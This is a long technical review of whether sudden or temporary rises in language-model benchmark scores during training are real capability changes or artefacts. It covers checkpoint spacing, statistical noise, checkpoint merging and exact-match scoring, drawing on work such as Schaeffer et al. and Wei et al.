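# Sudden and temporary capability jumps in language-model training: real transitions or measurement artefacts

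## What a capability jump is and what could explain it

A capability jump is an abrupt rise in a language model's test score between two nearby points in its training. Some jumps last until training ends, but in others the score falls most or all of the way back within the same run. Researchers disagree about whether jumps reflect real changes in what the model can do or come from how it was measured. A related dispute, over "emergent abilities", concerns differences between small and large models. Judging a particular jump requires some knowledge of how training proceeds, how researchers test a model during training, and how much the timing of those tests affects the shape of the score curve.

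### Training and testing a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a large set of numbers that start at random values and change during training. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the per-token probability p, which the model assigned to the token that actually follows, and computes a penalty of −ln p. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, measured in nats.

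At each training step, the program computes the loss on a batch of text, works out which small change to each weight would lower that loss, and adjusts the weights. The optimiser is the rule that turns this information into weight changes, and the learning rate sets how large the changes are. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and lower it later in the run.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a model with 124 million weights five times, each time with a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). Each step used 256 sequences of 128 tokens, about 33,000 tokens in all, so a run of one million steps used about 33 billion. They asked the model at various stages to continue "This is". At step 0 it produced random words, and after 100 steps it produced a string of commas. After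 1,000 steps it kept repeating "of the first", and by step 10,000 it could finish the sentence sensibly.

They could look back in this way because they had saved checkpoints, copies of the weights at particular steps, which researchers can load later and test however they like. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, did this for nine public models with between 410 million and 13 billion weights. Their 91 short tasks included turning a verb into its "-ing" form, naming a country's currency, and translating a Spanish word and then reversing its letters. They tested checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart and scored the answers by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is correct. They counted a task as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%. By this measure, the models acquired the tasks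 in a similar order, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The agreement did not hold when Liu and colleagues set the threshold relative to each model's own best score, so the point at which a model counts as having acquired an ability depends partly on the choice of threshold.

### Why the loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly

The loss is an average over very many predictions, and any single ability affects few of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and that the model's probability for those tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.9 between two checkpoints. The loss on those tokens drops by 4.5 nats, but the average loss drops by only 0.000045 nats, which is too small to notice on a curve with values around 2 or 3.

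In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a theory. They assume that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each either learned or not. The k-th most common skill matters for a fraction of predictions proportional to k^−(1+α), where α is a positive constant, and learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. Once the model has learned the n most common skills, the loss it could still remove is (b − a) multiplied by the combined frequency of the remaining skills. This removable loss is roughly proportional to n^−α, so it falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill abruptly. If the number of training steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the removable loss after S steps falls as S^(−α/(1+α)).

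To check that networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, some of which appeared far more often than others. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular bits of a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss declined smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 tasks, in which the transition in the averaged loss was 22.6 times broader than the transition in the median task.

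Both experiments used data made of separable skills, so they show that averaging can smooth out jumps, but not how much of ordinary language has that structure. When Michaud and colleagues compared real language models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several. Chang and colleagues instead tracked changes during training, using one million tokens from text the models had not trained on. The loss on many of these tokens rose or fell suddenly while the loss on the whole corpus declined smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, grouped examples whose losses changed at the same time. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the groups corresponded to digit positions. When the researchers also split each loss change by the direction in which the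 weights had moved, they could also identify the skill of carrying a digit. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against a jump in a particular ability.

### Abruptness across model sizes and abruptness within one run

Much of the published argument about sudden abilities concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of its examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion weights. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose sharply only at 68 billion, and Wei and colleagues stress that the size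 at which an ability appears is not fixed. They also call the change a phase transition, a term from physics that machine-learning researchers use loosely.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, drew two defining marks out of this literature. One is sharpness: the ability seems to go from absent to present almost instantly. The other is unpredictability: nobody can say beforehand at which size this will happen. (They go on to argue that both marks are mostly products of the scoring rule.)

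Each point on the graphs in this debate is a separate model, usually tested after its training had ended, so the graphs don't show how any one model changed during training. Jumps do occur during training, and *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, discusses an early example alongside the later results on model size. At some point during the month in which OpenAI trained the original GPT in 2018, the model became markedly better at judging the sentiment of a sentence, a task it had not been specifically trained to do.

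Jumps between model sizes and jumps within a training run call for different evidence. Models of different sizes start from different weights and sometimes differ in data and settings too, whereas each checkpoint in a run is trained from the one before. "Unpredictable" means unpredictable from smaller models in the first case and from earlier checkpoints in the second. A model can lose an ability only within a run. If a large model does worse than a medium-sized one, that doesn't show that it forgot anything, because it may never have had the ability.

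*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) combines the two axes, model size and number of training steps, by comparing intermediate checkpoints by their training loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and on C-Eval, a Chinese test, scores began to improve once the loss fell below a certain value. On this view, a small model late in training and a large model early in training should have similar abilities if their losses match. This helps explain why scores rise, but a simple loss threshold cannot explain why a score drops again after a temporary jump, because the loss usually keeps falling.

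### Four shapes of score curve

A lasting jump is a rise in capability that the model keeps. The best-studied example is from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured how much a model gains from a longer context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The gain was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to roughly 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of the run. Induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, formed during the same period. Unusually, the change was widespread enough to leave a small bump in the overall loss. Olsson and colleagues caution that they had measurements at only 15 points in training for their larger models, so changes that appear simultaneous in those models may not have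 happened very close together.

A spike is a jump followed by a fall within the same run, as when a score rises from 30% to 62% and drops back to 31% a few checkpoints later. Whether the rise was real and, if so, why the model lost the ability are separate questions. A return to the old level does not prove that the rise was spurious. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe experiments on synthetic data in which models acquired in-context learning and later lost it while their training loss was still improving.

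In a temporary dip, by contrast, the score falls and then recovers. One of the five runs by Chang and colleagues had a small temporary increase in loss near step 500,000. Engineers call a sudden rise of this kind a "loss spike", which can be confusing because it would normally appear as a dip on a graph of test scores. If the first checkpoint someone tests is at the bottom of a dip, the recovery looks exactly like a jump.

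Slow drift is change spread over many checkpoints, with no abrupt part. Chang and colleagues tracked it by fitting a smooth curve to each token's loss and adding up every rise in that curve. They call the total forgettability. Abilities can drift too. Barez and colleagues cite work on how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. The match peaks while certain components of the model are specialising, then declines even as the model gets better at predicting text.

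### How checkpoint spacing and the time axis change the picture

These shapes are partly in the hands of whoever draws the graph. Imagine a run of 100 billion tokens and a four-option test on which guessing gives 25%. The score stays at 25% until 40 billion tokens, climbs at a constant rate to 85% at 60 billion, and remains there. The true curve is a ramp of 3 points per billion tokens. What an observer sees depends on which checkpoints exist:

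| Checkpoints tested (billions of tokens) | Scores | Largest rise between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 38, 40, 42, 44, … 60, 62 | 25, 25, 31, 37, … 85, 85 | 6 points |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 25, 25, 85, 85 | 60 points |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 25, 25, 55, 85 | 30 points |

The last two rows have the same spacing and differ only in where the grid starts, yet one shows a single leap and the other a climb in two stages. The apparent start of the jump also moves. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the checkpoint where the change accelerates most, meaning the next difference exceeds the previous one by the largest amount. In the table, this rule gives 40 billion tokens for the first two grids and 30 billion for the third.

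The gap between checkpoints can be longer than the change being studied. Olsson and colleagues observed a change that ran from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If checkpoints were saved every 20 billion tokens, the whole change would be over before the first one. Many projects also save checkpoints less often as training goes on. Chang and colleagues began with one every 100 steps and finished with one every 25,000. Under that schedule, a rise lasting 20,000 steps would spread over dozens of checkpoints early in the run but could fall entirely between two near the end.

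A logarithmic time axis, on which each tenfold increase takes up the same width, also changes how steep a rise looks. The slope of a curve on such an axis is its ordinary slope multiplied by the time elapsed, so the same gain per token looks ten times steeper at 50 billion tokens than at 5 billion. The ramp from the example fills 20% of an ordinary axis from 0 to 100 billion tokens, but only about 6% of a logarithmic axis from 0.1 to 100 billion, where it looks more than three times as steep. An early rise, between 1 and 1.5 billion tokens, looks less steep on the logarithmic axis. It fills the same 6% there, but only 0.5% of the ordinary axis, where it looks almost vertical.

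Critics have raised both points against emergent abilities, and Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, has answered them for model size. The arithmetic results still rise sharply between 7 and 13 billion weights when replotted on an ordinary axis. Wei grants that testing more model sizes might give a smooth curve, but argues that nobody could predict the rise from the flat stretch before it even then. The objection that there are too few models is much easier to test within a single run, because saving more checkpoints takes far fewer resources than training more models. Almost any rise will show some width if the checkpoints are close enough together, so stating that width in tokens or steps is more informative than calling the curve "sudden".

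### The rival explanations, in the order to check them

Once a jump shows up at more than one spacing, five explanations remain open, listed below roughly from easiest to hardest to test. Saved answers and checkpoints are often enough to test the early ones, while the last may require new training runs and a close look inside the model.

1. Noise: the test has so few questions, or its score varies so much from one checkpoint to the next, that a rise of this size could happen by chance.
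2. The scoring rule: the per-token probabilities improve gradually, and a rule such as exact match converts the gradual improvement into an abrupt one.
3. Training data and answer format: shortly before the jump the model trained on the test questions or on text resembling them, or it learned the form in which the test expects an answer.
4. The optimiser: a change in the learning rate, or a burst of unstable updates, moved the score for a while or revealed what the model had already learned.
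5. Internal change: the model acquired a new mechanism, or reorganised existing ones, and can now do something it could not do before.

A single jump can have several of these causes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a new internal algorithm may form and a thresholded score may exaggerate how suddenly it formed. Similarly, if a developer lowers the learning rate late in a run and adds more exam-style text to the data at the same time, the model might improve for both reasons, and exact-match scoring could make the combined improvement look sudden. Finding one cause therefore does not rule out the others. Olsson and colleagues had good reason to suspect an internal change, but they still checked whether their window coincided with a scheduled change in the learning rate or another training setting, and found that it did not.

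## Is the jump larger than the noise?

A measured score can rise between two checkpoints even if the model has not improved. A test contains only some of the possible questions. If the model samples its answers from its output probabilities, repeating the same test can give a different score. Each training step also changes the weights slightly, which flips some answers between right and wrong. A run with another seed would have followed a somewhat different curve. These sources of noise need different remedies. For example, adding questions makes the score for one set of weights more precise but may do little to reduce the fluctuations caused by changes in the weights.

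### How precisely a finite test measures one checkpoint

Suppose a model would answer a fraction p of all questions of some kind correctly, and a test contains n of them, drawn at random. Each answer is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance p(1 − p), so the measured accuracy has a standard deviation, called the standard error, of √(p(1 − p)/n). HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, has 164 items. If the true accuracy is 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 164) = 0.036, or 3.6 points. About two thirds of such tests would give a score between 26% and 34%, and about one in twenty would differ from the true accuracy by more than 7 points. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so at the same accuracy it would still be 1.3 points on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems.

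Part of this error comes from the choice of questions and part from the sampling of answers. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly. The variance p(1 − p) is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which comes from sampling, plus the variance of the pᵢ across questions, which comes from the choice of questions. If the model always answers the same 30% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest, sampling adds nothing and repeating the test gives the same score. If it has a 60% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the others, sampling contributes 2.7 points and the choice of questions 2.3 points. (Their squares add up to the square of 3.6.) With 16 attempts at each question, the sampling part would fall to 0.7 points, but the part from the choice of questions would stay at 2.3.

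Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling. This makes the score repeatable for a given checkpoint. The score can still change a good deal at the next checkpoint, because a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two almost equally probable continuations.

### Comparing two checkpoints on the same questions

Checkpoints from one run are normally tested on the same questions, so an unusually easy set raises all their scores. Treating two scores as independent therefore usually overstates the error in their difference. A paired test instead compares the two checkpoints' results on each question. If b of the n questions change from wrong to right and c change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

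Take a model that solves 49 of the 164 problems at one checkpoint and 66 at the next, a rise of 10.4 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 5.2 points. But the same totals can arise in very different ways:

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Rise | Paired standard error | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10.4 points | 2.8 points | 0.0005 |
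| 42 | 25 | 10.4 points | 4.9 points | about 0.05 |

The last column comes from McNemar's test. If the two checkpoints were equally good, each changed question would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 3 would then be very rare, while one at least as uneven as 42 to 25 would happen about one time in twenty. Anyone who saved only the two totals cannot tell these cases apart, so it is worth keeping the answers to individual questions.

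A small p-value in this test means that the two checkpoints perform differently on questions of this kind. The difference may still be temporary. Even where the curve is flat, changes in the weights can make neighbouring checkpoints differ by more than the paired error.

### The luck of the best checkpoint

People usually find a jump by noticing the highest point on a curve, or on dozens of curves, rather than by comparing two checkpoints they chose in advance. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 30% and it is measured independently 100 times, each time on a fresh set of 164 problems. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will be about 39%, or 9 points too high. The next score will probably be close to 30% again, and the model will seem to have gained an ability and lost it. Someone who follows 20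 such tests has 2,000 scores, the best of which will be about 12 points too high.

Rises between adjacent scores are even more misleading, because both scores contain errors. The standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 3.6, or 5.1 points, and the largest of the 99 rises will typically be 12 or 13 points from noise alone. To keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the run near 5%, an observer would have to ignore any rise below about 17 points. For a single rise chosen in advance, the limit is about 8 points.

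These figures assume that each checkpoint is tested on a fresh set of questions. If all checkpoints are tested on the same questions, a set that happens to be easy raises every score, so it can't make one checkpoint stand out. The relevant standard deviation is then that of the random variation in score from one checkpoint to the next, which has to be measured. The factor of 2.5 still applies.

*LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan et al., 2025) reports scores for 120 checkpoints of K2, an open model with 65 billion weights. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the final checkpoint scored 10 points below the best one. If the model's ability had stayed constant and only noise moved the scores, the best of 120 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 points would therefore explain the whole gap, while 2 points would explain only half. Without an estimate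 of the noise, the gap is not evidence that the model lost programming ability.

Single questions leave even more room for selection. Liu, Tan and colleagues scored all 1,319 GSM8K questions at each of the 120 checkpoints. The total score rose almost in a straight line, while individual questions followed very different patterns. The model answered one question, about a tutor's earnings over two weeks, correctly at every checkpoint from the 21st onwards. It answered 308 others correctly fewer than five times. The researchers also consider "disappearing abilities", which earlier checkpoints have and later ones lack, but they describe their whole analysis of individual capabilities as observational. How much such a case proves depends on how it was chosen. They included the tutor question, for instance, because it had the highest success rate of all 1,319.

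Anyone who searches the same record for the steepest fall will find large falls by chance alone. Suppose the model has a constant 50% chance on every question at every checkpoint, and compare one block of ten checkpoints with the next ten. A given question has a 0.0013 probability of falling by seven or more correct answers, say from nine to two, so one or two of the 1,319 questions should do so. If the analyst can also place the two blocks anywhere in the run, several questions should show a fall of eight or more. Most real questions are easier or harder than a coin toss, which makes such falls rarer, but fluctuations that persist over several checkpoints make them more common. Testing the model on new problems of the same type is a better check. A model that can no longer multiply hours by wages should fail on those too, but a chance fall on one selected question should not carry over to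 them.

### How much scores wobble during training

Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed seven models with between 150 million and 13 billion parameters, trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. They saved checkpoints every few hundred to a thousand steps and tested them on nine categories of task. The largest model's scores rose and fell throughout training in every category except machine translation. Answers to many individual questions flipped between right and wrong long after the early phase.

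Nishida and colleagues measured this as the average absolute change in score between neighbouring checkpoints over the last fifth of the run. They also measured how much the answers themselves changed, whether right or wrong. Neither measure fell consistently as the models grew.

Repeating a training run with different seeds would measure the noise more completely, but few groups can afford to do this for a large model. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether the last checkpoints of a single run can serve as a substitute. They trained 20 models with a billion weights each. Ten runs differed only in their initial weights, and the other ten only in the order of the training data. For each benchmark, they averaged the scores of the last 20 checkpoints in each run and took the standard deviation of these averages across runs. They compared this with the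 variation in scores among the last checkpoints of a run, divided by the mean score.

The benchmarks with the largest wobble also varied most between runs. R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with another can account for, was 0.82 for different initial weights and 0.86 for different data orders. For the average change between checkpoints over the whole run, it was 0.95. The last few checkpoints can therefore indicate, with little compute, which benchmarks are noisy. But a high R² does not mean that the different kinds of noise are equally large, so the wobble in a single run is not a reliable estimate of the spread between seeds. Some seeds may also produce an ability while others don't, and a standard deviation describes that split badly.

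The noise between checkpoints varies widely by benchmark. Heineman and colleagues measured it over the last 30 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the version with 7 billion weights, the standard deviation was 0.3% of the mean score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a text, 6.3% on HumanEval and 7.5% on MBPP. At a mean score of 30%, the HumanEval figure is 1.9 points. This is well below the standard error of 3.6 points, as expected when every checkpoint is tested on the same 164 problems.

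An estimate of the wobble is uncertain. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, a standard deviation computed from k checkpoints has a relative error of about 1/√(2(k − 1)), which is 35% for five checkpoints and 16% for twenty. The scores should come from a stretch of training without a trend, because a trend would inflate the estimate. With a wobble of 2 points, the largest of 99 rises would have to exceed about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

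### When a large test is still unsteady

Adding questions to a benchmark does not always make its score less noisy. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from several benchmarks and found that the benefit of extra questions often faded after the first thousand or so. Their largest benchmark, AutoBencher, had about 30,000 questions that a language model had written from Wikipedia articles. Its score fluctuated more than the score on a subset of only 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science. A large sample averages out random variation that affects each question separately, but not a change in the model's weights that affects many questions in the same direction.

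Heineman and colleagues cite BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, as a benchmark with little statistical error but high noise between checkpoints. One possible cause of such noise on any yes/no test is a model that swings between always answering "yes" and always answering "no". If a fraction q of the correct answers is "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores q, and one that always answers "no" scores 1 − q. Switching from "no" to "yes" changes the score by 2q − 1. If 62% of the correct answers are "yes", the score rises 24 points, from 38% to 62%, although the model reads the passages no better than before.

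With 3,000 questions, the standard error of each score would be only 0.9 points, so the jump would be statistically significant. If the model later went back to "no", the jump would also look like a spike. Researchers can guard against this by counting the model's "yes" answers at each checkpoint, or by averaging its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" with its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". That average is 50% whether the model always answers "yes" or always answers "no".

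Subtler swings can mislead a comparison between two training methods. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained some models on artificial sequences of brackets for 500 steps before ordinary training. Earlier work had reported that such a warm-up improved models' grammar. The researchers tested this with BLiMP, which measures how often a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. At step 10,000, a model with 500 million weights scored 2.93 points higher with the warm-up than without it. Over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, however, the average difference was −0.28 points, and the model with the warm-up scored higher at only two of the six.

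The standard deviation of the six differences was 2.02 points, so the gain at step 10,000 was only 1.6 standard deviations above their mean. If the six were independent, the standard error of that mean would be about 0.8 points, so the warm-up had no detectable effect. BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so the standard error due to the limited number of questions would be below 0.2 points. The variation must therefore come from the weights. It was concentrated in the parts of the test about word meaning, such as quantifiers, where the differences had an average standard deviation of 5.7 points, compared with 0.9 for syntax.

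In six of 12 combinations of model size and training data, the difference on BLiMP at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the six-checkpoint average. For an average over ten other benchmarks, the sign never changed. In a longer run of a model with 3 billion weights, the BLiMP difference was −3.1 points after 21 billion tokens, −10.3 after 42 billion and −1.2 after 63 billion. Someone who saw only the middle measurement might conclude that the warm-up had badly damaged the model's grammar.

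### Merging checkpoints and repeating the answers

If the weights fluctuate around a steady course, averaging several neighbouring checkpoints should give weights closer to that course. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines this averaging, called checkpoint merging, with repeated sampling of answers. The merged model is used only for testing, and training continues from the original weights.

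They write the weights at step t as θₜ = θₜ* + εₜ, where θₜ* is the steady course and εₜ is random noise with variance Σ. If the noise in N checkpoints is independent, the noise in their average has variance Σ/N. If the noise terms have an average correlation of ρ, the variance becomes (Σ/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ). With five checkpoints, merging removes 80% of the variance when ρ is 0, but only 40% when ρ is 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that ρ is close to 0 when billions of tokens separate the checkpoints. The derivation concerns the weights, though. The variance of the score shrinks by the same factor only if the score changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the weights. (Merging also has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate, so a merged model can be better as well as steadier.)

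The measure used for the answers is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. One way to estimate it is to generate m answers, count the S correct ones and compute the chance that k answers drawn from the m include a correct one. That chance is 1 − C(m − S, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For large m, this estimate has a variance of about k²(1 − p)^(2(k − 1)) × p(1 − p)/m, whereas a single attempt has a variance of p(1 − p).

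Whether that is an improvement depends on the difficulty of the problem. Wang and colleagues generated 16 answers per problem and reported Pass@16 as their main measure. With k equal to m, the estimate is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the formula for large m no longer applies. At p = 0.3, the exact variance is 0.21 for a single attempt and 0.003 for Pass@16. At p = 0.05, it is 0.048 for a single attempt and 0.246 for Pass@16. Pass@16 can still be more informative on hard problems, despite the higher variance, because it responds more strongly to progress. When p rises from 0.05 to 0.10, Pass@16 rises from 0.56 to 0.81.

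To judge the results, they used Kendall's tau, a measure of how consistently later checkpoints score higher than earlier ones. It compares all pairs of checkpoints and equals 1 if the later one always wins and 0 if it wins half the time. A tau of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the expected order. Merging four checkpoints, which they had saved every 12.5 billion tokens, raised tau on 13 of 14 benchmarks. A selection shows how uneven the gains were:

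| Benchmark | Single checkpoints | 4 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| HumanEval | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| GSM8K | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

MMLU was the exception among the 14, and GSM8K hardly changed. Merging twelve checkpoints helped on these two but removed most of the gain on CMATH. In a separate comparison of three models, merging five checkpoints lowered tau on HumanEval from 0.38 to 0.31 for the largest model (8 billion weights). It also slightly lowered tau on both mathematics tests for the smallest (1 billion weights).

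Repeated sampling helped on programming and mathematics but hurt on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, tau fell from 0.89 with greedy decoding to 0.71 with Pass@4. Guessing is the likely reason, since picking at random among four options gives a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend Pass@k only for tasks in which the model writes out its answer.

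On four mathematics and programming tests, the full method raised the average tau from 0.64 to 0.80 for the smallest model and from 0.65 to 0.81 for the largest. These improvements are uncertain. For the smallest model on HumanEval, tau rose from 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.57) to 0.49 (0.00 to 0.89), but the intervals overlap widely.

Kendall's tau is highest when a curve rises steadily, so a real but temporary ability lowers it just as noise does. The results support merging as a way to follow long-term progress, but they cannot show that the bumps merging removed were spurious.

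### What averaging can erase

Suppose the scores at five successive checkpoints are 30%, 30%, 62%, 31% and 30%. The middle score is more than 30 points above its neighbours, which on a test of 164 questions is about six standard errors of the difference. That is far too large to be explained by sampling luck or the choice of questions. Nishida and colleagues show that, if the weights of neighbouring checkpoints are close together, the score of their merged model is approximately the mean of their separate scores, which here is 37%. As the five-checkpoint window moves along the run, the spike becomes a plateau about 6 points high and five checkpoints long. In general, merging N checkpoints reduces a spike at a single checkpoint to about 1/N of its height.

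The approximation may fail at the spike, because it assumes that the score changes almost linearly between neighbouring checkpoints, and a 32-point jump casts doubt on that. Wang and colleagues report a merged model that scored higher than every checkpoint that went into it, which would be impossible if its score were the mean of theirs. Even if the merged model scored only 30%, the middle checkpoint might still have had the ability, and a merged score of 60% would not prove that all five checkpoints had it.

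Averaging the scores instead of the weights avoids this problem, since the result is a true mean. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints, the share of pairs in which small models correctly predicted the ranking of larger ones rose from 68.9% to 71.3%, averaged over 30 tasks. But averaged scores flatten a spike just as much, and they lag behind when a model is improving quickly.

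Wang and colleagues defend merging by arguing that an evaluation should measure a model's underlying capability, not a passing state of its weights. That is reasonable when choosing between two training methods. But it counts every short-lived state as noise, which rules out in advance the possibility that an ability appeared briefly. The merged curve is therefore useful alongside the original but shouldn't replace it.

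If checkpoints are saved more often, averaging them flattens short spikes less. If a spike lasts 2,000 steps and the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, a window of five checkpoints is wider than the spike. With checkpoints every 100 steps, the same window fits inside it. But the noise in such closely spaced checkpoints is likely to be strongly correlated, so averaging removes less of it. At a correlation of ρ = 0.8, merging five checkpoints removes only 16% of the variance in the weights.

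## Does the scoring rule create the jump?

A rise too large to be noise may still be abrupt because of the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument against emergent abilities in 2023. Their evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes, but the mathematics applies equally well to successive checkpoints of one model. The argument explains steep rises much better than falls.

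### How a smooth loss becomes a steep score

Schaeffer and colleagues start from the finding that a language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, roughly as a power law. They suppose that the loss on the tokens of a particular task falls the same way, so a model with N weights has a loss of (N/c)^−a per token, where c and a are positive constants. They use the power law as an illustration and do not need that exact form. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, so p = exp(−(N/c)^−a), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

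The scoring rule comes in at the next step. Suppose the correct answer has L tokens and the scoring rule is exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Per-token probability p | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match, p^10 | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
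| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Exact match gains 11 points from the first row to the second, where p rises by 0.3. From the third row to the fourth, p rises by only 0.05, but exact match gains 25 points. The slope of p^L is L × p^(L−1), so a small gain in p adds over 300 times as much to the score at p = 0.95 as it does at p = 0.5.

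The last column of the table shows the same progress under a linear rule. Token edit distance counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer. If the model's only errors are wrong tokens, the expected distance is L(1 − p), which is linear in p. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. When the correct option's probability on a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, accuracy rises from 0 to 1, while the Brier score falls only from 0.52 to 0.48.

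Small tests can make a jump look sharper. If a model has a probability of p = 0.5 of getting each token right, it should get about one ten-token answer in a thousand right, so it would score exactly zero on a test of 164 such questions about 85% of the time. The test would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. A flat stretch before a jump may therefore be slow progress that the test is too small to detect.

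Exact match also shifts the visible rise to larger models. Under the power law, p^L equals exp(−L(N/c)^−a), which is the single-token curve with c replaced by c × L^(1/a). A model must therefore be L^(1/a) times larger to score as well on L tokens as on one. If a is 0.5, ten tokens require a model 100 times larger. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives the same factor for answers with several fields.

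On a logarithmic axis, though, increasing L only moves the curve to the right without changing its shape. For any L, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a model about 22^(1/a) times larger, which is nearly 500 times when a is 0.5. The formula can therefore explain a score that stays near zero for a long time and then climbs, but not a leap from almost zero to almost perfect between two models of similar size, unless p itself changes quickly.

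Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent and do not occur at a constant rate. The formula can therefore mislead when questions differ in difficulty. If p is 1 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the rest, its average is 0.8, but exact match on ten tokens is 50%, far above the 11% the table gives for 0.8. When analysing a real jump, applying the formula to each question separately and then averaging the results avoids this error.

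### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the argument on arithmetic, one of the best-known examples of emergence. They asked four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, performance rose sharply with model size when measured by exact match, but improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance.

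They then generated more test questions and scored the answers by exact match again. All four models scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies. This is good evidence that the small models had seemed to lack the ability partly because the original test had too few questions to detect low accuracy. However, four model sizes are too few to show much about the shape of the curve between them.

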